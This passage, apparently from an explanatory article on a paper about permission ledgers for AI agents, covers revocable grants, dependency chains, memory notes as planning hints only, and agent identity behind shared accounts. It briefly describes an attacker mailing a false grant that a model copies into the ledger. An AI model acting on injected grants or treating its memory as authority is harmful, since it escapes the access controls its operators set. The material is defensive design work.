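| g2 | Manager | Agent | Export customer data | No | g1 | No date |
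| g3 | Administrator | Agent | Export customer data | No | None | No date |

When the agent proposes an export, the runtime looks for a grant that covers it and follows the "depends on" column back to the administrator. The runtime allows the export if every grant along the way is still in force. After the administrator revokes g1, g2 fails this test but g3 passes. In the dependent world, g3 would also depend on g1, so both would fail.

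The ledger has to cover everyone who can pass on the right, because an agent's record of its own grants may not be enough. Suppose the administrator has given the export right separately to the agent, Bob and Carol, and Carol may also have given it to Bob. The administrator then revokes the agent's and Bob's grants, and Bob tries to pass the right to the agent. This is valid only if Bob still has a grant from Carol, which the agent's record of its own grants doesn't show.

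The agent's text memory can contain the purpose of the exports, the format a customer prefers and the outcome of last week's attempt. It can also contain "I may export customer data", as long as the runtime uses this only as a hint for planning and never as grounds for allowing an export. A summary may merge or reword such notes without changing anyone's authority. The ledger should hold each grant, who gave it, its dependencies, its end date and any revocation, and rewinding the conversation must not change these records.

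The paper assumes that every grant and revocation comes from an authenticated source, and its benchmark counts announcements only if they arrive on a protected "authority" channel. A real company might announce a change by email or in a meeting, and someone would have to enter it in the ledger correctly. If the runtime let a model copy grants into the ledger from incoming mail, an attacker could send a false grant and the gate would enforce it.

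The runtime must also identify which agent is making each request. Choi and colleagues note that short-lived agents may share one service account, so an outside service can't distinguish them by the account alone. The gate has to identify the agent and check its grants before using the shared credential.
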